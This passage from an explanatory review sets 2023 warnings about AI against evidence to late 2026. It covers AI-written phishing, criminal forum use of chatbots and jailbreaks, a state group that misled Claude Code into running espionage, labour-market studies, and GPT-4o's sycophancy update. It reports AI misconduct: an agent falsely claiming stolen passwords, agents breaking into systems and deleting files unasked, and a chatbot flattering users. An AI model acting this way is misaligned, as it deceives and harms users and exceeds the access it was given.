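A 2024 experiment tested the more ordinary danger of a well-written email. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers in four groups. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient.

| Email | Share who clicked the link |
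|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Tailored by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI alone | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with a person checking | 56% |

The AI searched the web for each recipient's work and interests, and found accurate and useful information 88% of the time. With about 25 people in each group, a measured rate of 54% could be 20 points above or below the true rate, so the experiment is too small to show that AI and experts are equally good. The gap between tailored and generic emails is too large to be due to chance.

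A click is also not a loss, and people who have signed up for a study may be less careful than they would be at work. The main lesson is about cost. A scammer who sends N messages makes

profit = N × (p × v − c)

where p is the chance that a recipient pays, v is the average amount and c is the cost of each message. As an invented example, say that one recipient in 200 loses $2,000, so that each message brings in $10 on average. If an expert spends $20 worth of time on each email, the scam loses money, and it makes sense only against rich targets. If software writes the email for five cents, almost anyone is worth targeting. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make such campaigns up to 50 times as profitable when they reach enough people.

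That estimate describes what a scammer could earn if little else changed. But p falls when many scammers try the same thing and people grow wary. Defenders can use AI too, and one model the team tested as a filter recognised more than 97% of the phishing emails without wrongly flagging a legitimate one. So the experiment shows that Europol was right about what chatbots could do for phishing, but it doesn't measure how much more money criminals have made.

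### What criminals told each other

Most public evidence on criminals' use of AI comes from security companies, which sell protection, and from AI companies, which see only their own users. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, instead studied what criminals said to each other. They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge University collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (getting AI to write a program from plain-language requests). They kept 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

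The researchers used software to group the discussions by topic, and analysed 3,203 closely. One researcher also read more than 20,000 others. The headline number overstates how much criminals talked about AI, because the word list included "model" and "prompt", which people use for many other things. A language model that sorted the discussions put fewer than 3% of them under AI-assisted programming or hacking, and about a fifth of those turned out to be irrelevant.

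Hughes and colleagues found a lot of interest in AI on the forums but little disruption. They saw no credible account of a member using a language model to discover a new security flaw. Skilled members saved some time by asking a chatbot instead of a search engine about error messages, often for their day jobs or hobbies. Beginners benefited very little because they couldn't tell which part of the generated code was broken. When one member posted instructions for disguising malware with an AI model's help, another joked that a security analyst would need only an hour to deal with it.

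Hughes and colleagues give the best objection to Europol's assumption that lack of technical skill kept people out of computer crime. Since the 2000s, criminals have been able to rent attacks as a service, or download ready-made scripts, without understanding how they work. Most of these businesses are limited by dull work such as finding customers, avoiding bans and turning stolen goods into cash. A chatbot that writes code removes an obstacle that ready-made tools had already mostly removed.

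Europol's forecast about "dark LLMs" fared badly on the forums. Sellers advertised several chatbots, including the best known, WormGPT, that they said had no safeguards. Newspapers wrote about them at length, but forum members mostly asked for free access. The apparent developers of one product shut it down, complaining that the press had exaggerated and that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known trick. Talk of these products has declined since early 2024.

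Safeguards on the mainstream chatbots seem to have helped. Europol had found them easy to get around in 2023, but by late 2024 forum members were complaining that ways around them were hard to find and stopped working within days or a week. They turned to open models, which anyone can download and run, but found them slower and less capable. The safeguards' effect therefore depended on open models staying weak.

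AI made more difference to low-level fraud. Forum members used it to fill spam websites, run social media bots and write e-books, an idea Check Point had noticed in January 2023. Many also tried it in romance scams. One member claimed in early 2025 to answer victims with a cloned voice and, in rare cases, a live deepfake video call. But most schemes brought in little money and took a lot of manual work. Spam site owners complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors, and romance scammers complained that lonely people now talked to chatbots instead.

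### What forums cannot show

These forums are open to anyone, and government hackers and the better-organised criminal groups don't discuss their methods there. Hughes and colleagues found that discussion of deepfakes in corporate fraud was mostly speculation and links to news reports, so we can learn little from the forums about cases like Arup's.

Someone with a profitable method also has a reason to keep quiet. The researchers reply that successful techniques on these forums have always produced a trade in tools, guides and support, so they would expect to see one for AI by now. This is a good argument about small-time crime, but it doesn't apply to governments, which have no reason to sell their tools.

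The most important limit is that Hughes and colleagues' conclusion covers only the period up to the end of 2025. They were confident that AI had caused no major disruption by then, but they allowed that something could change in 2026. Their main advice to policymakers was "don't panic".

### Espionage with AI in charge

By then one case had already gone further than anything on the forums. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The operators had told the agent it was doing authorised security testing. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few decision points in each campaign. A few of the attacks succeeded.

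Critics doubted how much this had helped the attackers. Anthropic itself reported that the agent sometimes claimed to have stolen passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal that suggested a high failure rate, and stress that the agent mostly ran standard tools that anyone can download. Both are fair objections to calling the attack sophisticated, but an attacker who can try 30 organisations with a few hours of human attention doesn't need a high success rate.

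In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, saying that its hacking ability had improved sharply. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The distinction matters because a flaw does no harm until somebody works out how to exploit it.

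Governments reacted quickly. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months rather than years. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of security updates as AI uncovered old flaws (The Record). He expected the danger to come from people who were already skilled, which fits the forum study's findings.

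Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* on 3 November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in flaws being exploited. The security company VulnCheck, which Clubic quoted that month, counted more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws in 2026, over twice the 2025 total, and found that attackers still exploited about 1.4% of them. Because that share held steady while the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled.

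### The rise in autumn 2026

Three weeks later the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by criminals using AI agents built for legitimate security testing, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agents work fast, search exhaustively and cost little to run. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reported that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network. Attackers reportedly used one such tool in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

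The NCSC noted, however, that none of the weaknesses were new, that the agents used ordinary tools a typical attacker already had, and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now. The NCSC's annual review concluded that AI was unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient (NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026)).

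The agency attributed the rise partly to "cheap, capable open models". Two years earlier, forum members had complained that open models were too weak to be much use. The safeguards on mainstream chatbots may be as good as they were, but criminals now have less need to get around them.

Figures from Japan suggest a similar rise. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the earlier daily rate. The count covers all unauthorised access, and AI's part in it is partly a guess. One break-in at a supplier can also lead many of its customers to file reports.

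On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported. Three governments therefore describe a change at about the same time, but they share intelligence and read each other's warnings, so their accounts are not fully independent. Some AI agents have also broken into systems without any criminal asking them to.

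Attackers' tools may soon improve again. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. The institute had not planted a flaw in the test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A test network has no security team trying to stop the intruder, so the result measures ability rather than harm.

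### A forecast that can be scored

Unlike Europol, Britain's NCSC made a forecast with a date and something close to a probability. In May 2025 it wrote that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known flaws, which would increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. British intelligence assessors use a fixed scale on which "almost certain" means a chance of 95% or more. At 95%, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.0025 if it came true and 0.90 if it didn't.

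The attacks of autumn 2026 closely match the NCSC's forecast, since they exploited old weaknesses in greater volume. The score of 0.0025 is excellent, but the NCSC is judging its own forecast, which was a fairly safe one.

The agency has made such claims early before. The opening pages of its 2024 annual review (NCSC, 2024) already described criminals as "using AI to increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks", while OpenAI's reports from the same year described only limited help from AI. This is a reason to want loss figures and incident counts, as well as official statements, before treating the 2026 rise as measured.

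In November 2026 the NCSC told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, and named China as probably the best equipped to carry one out (The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026)). This newer forecast is still open, and anyone scoring it in November 2028 will need to decide how much of an attack AI has to run for the attack to count as "AI-powered".

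### The same worry on four dates

The verdict on AI-assisted intrusion depends heavily on when someone gives it.

| Date of scoring | Newest evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024, a year after Europol's warning | OpenAI and Microsoft saw hackers get limited help from chatbots | On a smaller scale |
| December 2025 | Little disruption on forums, one espionage campaign run mostly by AI | On a smaller scale |
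| 3 November 2026 | A surge in known flaws, no matching rise in attacks observed | On a smaller scale |
| 5 December 2026 | Britain, Japan and the United States describe more attacks | Came true late |

Sceptics could have defended their view for three and a half years before losing the argument within a month. The rise had begun by September, before the third date, but officials needed weeks to collect reports and recognise the pattern.

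Nobody yet knows whether stronger models changed fraud in 2026 as they seem to have changed intrusion. The FBI began counting AI-related fraud only with its 2025 figures, and its next annual report is not due until 2027.

### Verdict

**Fraud.** Criminals did use AI to deceive people, as Europol expected. AI was involved in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses in the FBI's figures, which is less than the warnings implied, although the true share could be several times higher. Europol didn't say when it expected the harm to occur, but the Arup fraud came within a year of its report. AI was clearly a cause of that fraud, but its effect on the overall totals is doubtful because they were climbing steeply before ChatGPT existed.

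**Intrusion.** AI-assisted attacks are now happening across several sectors and countries. No agency has published what they cost, so the evidence for their scale is official descriptions of a marked rise. The worry came true, but later than most of BlackBerry's survey respondents expected. They had expected trouble within one or two years, and the broad rise took more than three and a half. Europol again gave no date. AI made the attacks faster and cheaper, but they were possible because victims had left weaknesses unrepaired. Europol's narrower claim, that people without technical knowledge would become capable attackers, remains unsettled. The forum evidence up to 2025 counts against it, and nobody has shown how skilled the attackers of autumn 2026 were.

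## Jobs and hiring

The worry about jobs came with more numbers than any other, but most of those numbers did not measure job loss. Before someone loses a job to AI, the AI has to be able to do part of the work, a worker or employer has to use it, the tasks have to change, and the employer has to decide that it needs fewer people. The famous figures of 2023 covered only the first step.

### What "exposed" meant

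The most influential measure comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. They took 19,265 tasks from O*NET, a database of American occupations, and had both human reviewers and GPT-4 put each task into one of three groups:

- **E0**, if a language model would save little time or lower the quality.
- **E1**, if ChatGPT alone could at least halve the time the task takes, with no loss of quality.
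- **E2**, if only extra software built on top of the model could do that.

The main score for an occupation counts E2 tasks at half weight, because somebody still has to build the software:

exposure = E1 + 0.5 × E2

E1 and E2 are shares of the occupation's tasks. If 20% of a job's tasks are E1 and 40% are E2, its exposure is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 40%. By this measure, about 80% of American workers had jobs with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had jobs with at least half exposed.

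The result depends heavily on the weight given to software that did not yet exist. Based on the human labels, 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to the language model alone. Counting in full every task that also required such software (E2) raised the figure to 49%. The human reviewers knew language models well but mostly did not know the occupations they were rating. GPT-4 and the reviewers agreed about two-thirds of the time on the main score.

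Eloundou and colleagues did not distinguish between AI that helps a worker and AI that replaces one, and they made no prediction about when anybody would adopt it. A simple model shows why the distinction matters. Suppose AI halves the time needed for a share e of a job's work, and the price of the work falls in line with the hours. If η is the percentage by which customers buy more when the price falls by 1%, then

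new employment / old employment = (1 − e/2)^(1 − η)

The same exposure score is compatible with either a fall or a rise in employment. When half the work is exposed (e = 0.5), employment falls by 13% if customers hardly respond to lower prices (η = 0.5), stays the same if η is 1, and rises by a third if η is 2.

### How "exposed" became "lost"

In late March 2023 two Goldman Sachs economists, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. They added up parts of jobs, so four people with a quarter of their work exposed count as one job. They expected AI to assist most exposed workers. In the United States, they thought it might replace about 7% of workers, assist 63% and leave 30% unaffected.

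The BBC reported in a headline that AI could "replace" the equivalent of 300 million jobs. Forbes went further, reporting that Goldman predicted 300 million jobs "will be lost or degraded". Goldman's economists had not said that the jobs would disappear or given a date for any losses, so their claim can't be scored as a forecast of job loss.

In May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that IBM would pause hiring for back-office roles that AI could do, and that AI could replace about 7,800 jobs over five years. The same month the British telecoms company BT announced up to 55,000 job cuts by 2030, and said that AI would replace about 10,000 of those jobs. Most of the other cuts were planned because BT would finish laying fibre cables, but many headlines put the two numbers side by side.

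### Adoption without layoffs in Denmark

The best evidence on the middle steps comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to government records. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots were expected to affect first, including software developers, journalists, customer support staff and office clerks.

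About 40% of workers had used a chatbot at work even where their employer did nothing to promote it. Where the employer encouraged chatbot use, supplied a chatbot and offered training, 93% had used one, and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day.

About 17% of chatbot users in workplaces with such programmes had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% of users in other workplaces. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks, which helps explain why employers did not immediately need fewer people.

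Humlum and Vestergaard then compared workers who adopted chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release:

effect = (change for adopters) − (change for non-adopters)

The estimated effects of chatbots on pay and hours were close to zero, and by December 2024 the data ruled out average effects larger than 2%. Chatbot users were slightly more likely to change occupation, and the pay of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than that of other workers, but there were too few of them to change the average noticeably.

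The finding about young workers matters most for judging whether AI caused job losses. Employment of early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. If AI were replacing junior staff, the fall should have been larger where people used it.

Employers that haven't adopted AI might also stop hiring juniors because they expect it to do that work soon, and the comparison would miss this effect. The records also end in December 2024, before AI agents became common at work.

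### Freelancers felt it first

Freelance platforms showed an effect much sooner. A client who buys one article or logo at a time can stop without laying anyone off, so the last steps between exposure to AI and lost work take days instead of years.

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most affected occupations, such as copy-editing, got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than freelancers in other fields. A strong record of past work did not protect them.

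Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu studied demand for workers using more than a million job posts from a global platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for work that AI could automate, such as writing and coding, had fallen 21% relative to posts for work that needed manual skills. Posts for image creation fell 17% after image generators appeared.

The drops in job postings on freelance platforms are among the clearest cases of AI reducing demand for human work, because they came soon after the tools were released and in the kinds of work the tools do. Freelance platforms account for a tiny part of employment, though, and a client who stops posting jobs may have moved the work to an employee who uses a chatbot.

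### Young workers on American payrolls

The most discussed evidence on ordinary jobs uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. It ranked occupations by the exposure score from *GPTs are GPTs* and divided them into five groups.

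Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three it rose about 10%. The headline figure is the shortfall relative to keeping pace:

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs is 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as employment among their less exposed peers. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of job losses across the economy. Employment at these firms grew about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed occupations.

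Young people fared worse in the job market because firms hired fewer of them. Departures fell among young workers, both in jobs exposed to AI and in jobs that were not. The harm from reduced hiring hardly appears in incident databases.

The study also uses Anthropic's data on whether people have Claude do a task for them or work through it with Claude. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but there was no such pattern where they mostly collaborate. This supports AI as a cause, since there is no obvious reason for a general hiring slump to differ between these two groups of occupations.

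### Comparing workers inside one firm

Much of the gap could come from which companies young people work for. The table shows two invented companies that employ young people in both exposed and other jobs. Neither treats the exposed jobs differently.

| Company | Least exposed jobs | Most exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking by a fifth | 10 → 8 | 100 → 80 |
| Growing by a fifth | 100 → 120 | 10 → 12 |
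| Both together | 110 → 128 | 110 → 92 |

The combined totals show a 28% shortfall in exposed jobs (1 − 92/128), but AI did not cause it. The exposed workers happened to be at the company that was shrinking, perhaps because it had lost a large customer or borrowed too much.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues deal with this by comparing jobs within each firm. With two kinds of job and two dates, their method comes down to

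γ = ln(exposed after / exposed before) − ln(unexposed after / unexposed before)

For the shrinking company this is ln(0.8) − ln(0.8), or zero, and it is also zero for the growing one. Suppose a third company goes from 100 to 90 unexposed jobs and from 100 to 81 exposed ones. Its γ is ln(0.81) − ln(0.90), or about −0.105, which means exposed jobs fell about 10% relative to the others. The subtraction removes the decline that both kinds of job shared.

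The comparison therefore removes anything that affects a whole firm equally, such as falling sales or a general hiring freeze. It doesn't remove causes that affect exposed occupations in particular, such as a decision to move programming abroad. It would also miss AI's effect if AI shrank a whole firm, such as a call centre that lost its clients to chatbots.

The within-firm shortfall for young workers was about 7% in the most exposed group of occupations and, oddly, larger in the next most exposed group, at 11%. When the researchers kept only the larger firms, the shortfall in the most exposed group fell to about 5% and they could no longer distinguish it from zero, while the shortfall in the next group rose slightly.

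The result is more modest than the earlier versions suggested. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) led with a 16% decline after controlling for shocks to firms. The 2026 version leads with a simpler estimate of 19%, and the researchers acknowledge that the within-firm estimates are sensitive to how they process the data. The simpler estimate requires fewer modelling choices but does less to separate the effect of AI from other causes.

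### Interest rates, overhiring and taxes

ChatGPT's effect on jobs is hard to separate from other changes around the time of its release. The Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March 2022, technology companies had just finished a hiring spree, and a change in tax law had made software development more expensive. Each of these might have hurt young office workers even without AI.

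Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some other respect. The table shows how much employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, at firms in the data since 2018.

| What the comparison holds constant | Relative fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
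| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 |
| How often job ads offer remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote-work ads and degrees together | 8.0 |

**Interest rates** seem to explain little of the gap. The jobs most sensitive to them, such as construction, have low AI exposure. The sensitivity estimates come from rate changes before 2020, so they may understate the effect on office work. But the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and started to fall.

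**Overhiring** explains more of the decline. The most exposed occupations had gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall cancelled the pandemic gain, and by November 2022 the two groups were roughly back where they had been in 2018 and 2019. The other 17 points came afterwards, whereas a correction for overhiring should have stopped near the old level. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the result, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly.

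**The tax rule**, which took effect in 2022, made American companies spread the deduction for research costs, including software development, over several years instead of taking it at once. The results that exclude technology firms are evidence against it as a main cause, and so is the gap's continued growth after Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025.

Education is the most serious alternative explanation for the gap. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, and with all three controls in the last row, the estimate is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Graduates who studied during the pandemic may have learned less, or employers may want fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is best at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach, so controlling for education could also remove part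 of AI's effect. The data aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

The payroll sample also overstates the national gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI. From 2022 to 2024 that gap was about 13 points at ADP's firms, but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, the government's large household survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services and differ most for education, health and public administration.

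AI has probably reduced hiring of young Americans for some office jobs. The within-firm estimates of 7% to 11% are a more defensible guess at the size of the effect than 19%, and the Danish results are a good reason to think that even those estimates may include effects of something other than AI.

### What employers say when they cut jobs

Layoffs look like better evidence because they come with a stated reason. Since 2023, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, has counted the American job cuts that employers attribute to AI. The total was about 72,000 by the end of 2025. In the first eleven months of 2026, employers attributed another 142,393 cuts to AI, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the firm's figures.

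AI cuts made up 21% of all announced job cuts through November 2026, up from about 5% in the same months of 2025. The share rose partly because the total shrank. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts all announced cuts at 692,510, down 41% from a year earlier, when the federal government alone had announced nearly 300,000. The number of AI cuts also grew about 2.6-fold.

Monthly figures vary widely. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, 28% of the month's total and more than sixteen times October's number. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, the most of any industry, and Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Cuts planned over several years can all be counted in a single month, and some may never happen. For comparison, American employers usually lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people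 a month.

Employers also have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role in job cuts. "We are reorganising around AI" sounds better to investors than "we hired too many people in 2021", but some companies may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), both Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast say that an employer's plan must name the work that AI changes. This is a useful test because an employer who can't say which tasks the software has taken over probably cut the jobs for another reason.

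Several employers have changed course:

- The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said that cost-cutting had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people for customer service again.
- Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs in 2025 because of a new AI voice system, then reversed the decision and apologised after the union challenged it.
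- IBM, which had planned to replace thousands of back-office staff, said in February 2026 that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year.
- Ford recently hired several hundred engineers because the quality of its automated tools still depended on expert checking, according to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026). Its chief executive, Jim Farley, had predicted in 2025 that AI would replace about half of America's white-collar workers.

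These reversals show that some employers overestimated what the software of the time could do, but not that all the jobs came back. Klarna's workforce had shrunk by about 40% by the time the company started recruiting again, mainly because it had not replaced people who left.

### Total employment and pay

If AI were transforming work on a large scale, the mix of occupations should be changing unusually fast. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tested this in October 2025 with an index of dissimilarity:

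D = ½ × Σ |share of workers in occupation i now − share at the start|

D is the proportion of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. If an economy has only clerks and nurses, and clerks go from 50% to 45% of workers while nurses go from 50% to 55%, D is 5%.

The researchers found that the American mix of occupations had changed slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did in the early years of the internet, by about one percentage point. Part of the shift had started before ChatGPT, and they saw no clear disruption. However, the index would hardly change if employers hired fewer junior workers, because an occupation that recruits fewer 23-year-olds and keeps its older staff stays almost the same size. The result is therefore compatible with the payroll study.

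Estimates of AI's net effect on total employment are small. Goldman Sachs, the source of the 300 million estimate, later estimated that AI had removed a net 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year, Wallstreetcn reported. That is about 190,000 a year in an economy with roughly 160 million jobs. The same article cites a study of nearly 22,000 American firms by the payments company Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs. The firms that spent the most on AI increased their staff by 10.2%, but growing firms can afford more software, so the study does not show that AI caused the hiring.

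Studies disagree about AI's effect on pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salaries between exposed and unexposed workers, and the Danish records show no effect on earnings. But *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, reports a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations where people use Claude heavily, with no detectable loss of employment. The effect was much larger for low-paid workers and absent for top earners. Wages at the bottom had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, so some of the decline may be a return to normal. The Apollo paper uses occupation-wide averages, so it isn't enough to overturn two studies that follow individual workers' pay.

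The largest estimate of missing jobs came in November 2026, when the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US calculated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attributed the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, which agrees with the payroll data.

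The fall of 700,000 was measured, but the 1.5 million is the gap between about 31.9 million actual jobs and a projected 33.4 million, so it depends on the projection. If the trend since 2019 were a quarter of a percentage point a year slower, the gap would shrink by nearly 600,000. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the gap.

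In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job ads in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, another sign of AI's influence, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. RAISE US has an interest in the subject, since it raised more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

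### Altman is "delighted to be wrong"

Executives at AI companies have made the boldest forecasts. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Unlike most warnings from 2023, his forecast has numbers and a deadline, so it can be scored in May 2030. American unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

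Sam Altman also warned in 2025 that many jobs would disappear completely. At a conference in Sydney in late May 2026, he said that the large loss of white-collar jobs he had expected had not happened and that his intuition about AI's economic effects had been wrong (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'*, 2026; Schwartz, *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'*, TechRadar, 2026).

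Wallstreetcn questioned the motives for the change of mind. It pointed out that AI companies preparing to sell shares needed a more appealing story, and that public hostility to AI had grown. It also gave a less cynical reason, that employment figures showed no sign of a catastrophe.

Amodei also softened his message but did not withdraw it. In May he argued that even if AI automated 90% of a person's work, the remaining 10% would create new demand for people. In June he wrote that he had meant his warning to help policymakers prepare, and that lasting unemployment was still a risk. Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary who runs RAISE US, told the Associated Press that month that unemployment could reach a level that would "destabilize our country and our democracy".

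The retreat didn't last long. In September Anthropic described how three levels of AI disruption might change the American job market, and The National reported this under the headline *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026). A scenario had become a headline about lost jobs, as "exposed" had in 2023. By late October Altman was again saying that AI would upend jobs, Fore (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*.

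Altman was right in May about total employment, which had not collapsed. He was less accurate about young workers, for whom the payroll gap had been widening for a year. Executives can gain both by exaggerating what their products will do and by calming people who fear them, so it is hard to tell from their forecasts which they are doing.

### Verdict

AI took work from freelance writers and designers within months of ChatGPT's release, and by 2026 employers were blaming it for a fifth of announced American layoffs. But the mass job loss that people inferred from 2023 figures has not happened. Unemployment is low, total employment has grown, and the largest estimate of missing jobs in the United States is 1.5 million, which AI only partly explains. Goldman Sachs's figure of 300 million was not a count of lost jobs, so it can't serve as the benchmark.

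Few of the 2023 warnings included a timeline. Freelancers were harmed almost immediately, while the effect on entry-level hiring became clear only in 2025 and was still growing in mid-2026. AI was clearly a cause of the harm on freelance platforms. It probably also hurt young employees, though how much is unknown. The evidence that it caused layoffs is mostly employers' own statements.

The worry about job losses came true, but on a smaller scale than feared. The narrower worry that AI is closing off entry-level office jobs is unsettled, because the gap in these jobs is real but nobody has shown how much of it AI caused.

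## Harms the early lists missed or ranked low

Some of the worst harms linked to AI since 2023 barely appeared on the early lists. Users became attached to chatbots that agreed with almost everything they wrote, and some of these users died by suicide. People used AI to make fake sexual pictures of classmates and strangers. AI agents deleted files and entered other organisations' systems without being told to.

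OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report the company published with that model in March 2023, is one place to check whether these harms were foreseen. OpenAI had asked more than 50 outside experts to help find GPT-4's dangers, and the report covers twelve kinds, from false statements to weapons.

### How approval turns into flattery

People tend to like replies that agree with them, so the human ratings OpenAI uses in training reward agreement. Researchers call the model's resulting tendency to agree with users sycophancy.

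In training, OpenAI combines several scores, or reward signals, for each reply. Suppose there are only two, a main signal m for correct and helpful replies and a signal u for users' approval, and that w is the weight on approval:

reward = (1 − w) × m + w × u

In an invented example, a user asks whether to leave a steady job for a weak business idea. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank reply scores higher overall if approval gets less than a third of the total weight. Above a third, the flattering reply scores higher, and training makes replies like it more common. A modest change in the weights can therefore make a chatbot flatter users unintentionally.

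According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

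OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. Its pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and liked it, but that trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured much the same approval that had helped to cause it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

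Withdrawing the update removed the worst of the flattery but not all of it. In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University, more than a third of Americans who use chatbots for company said their chatbot agreed with them too much.

### Deaths and lawsuits

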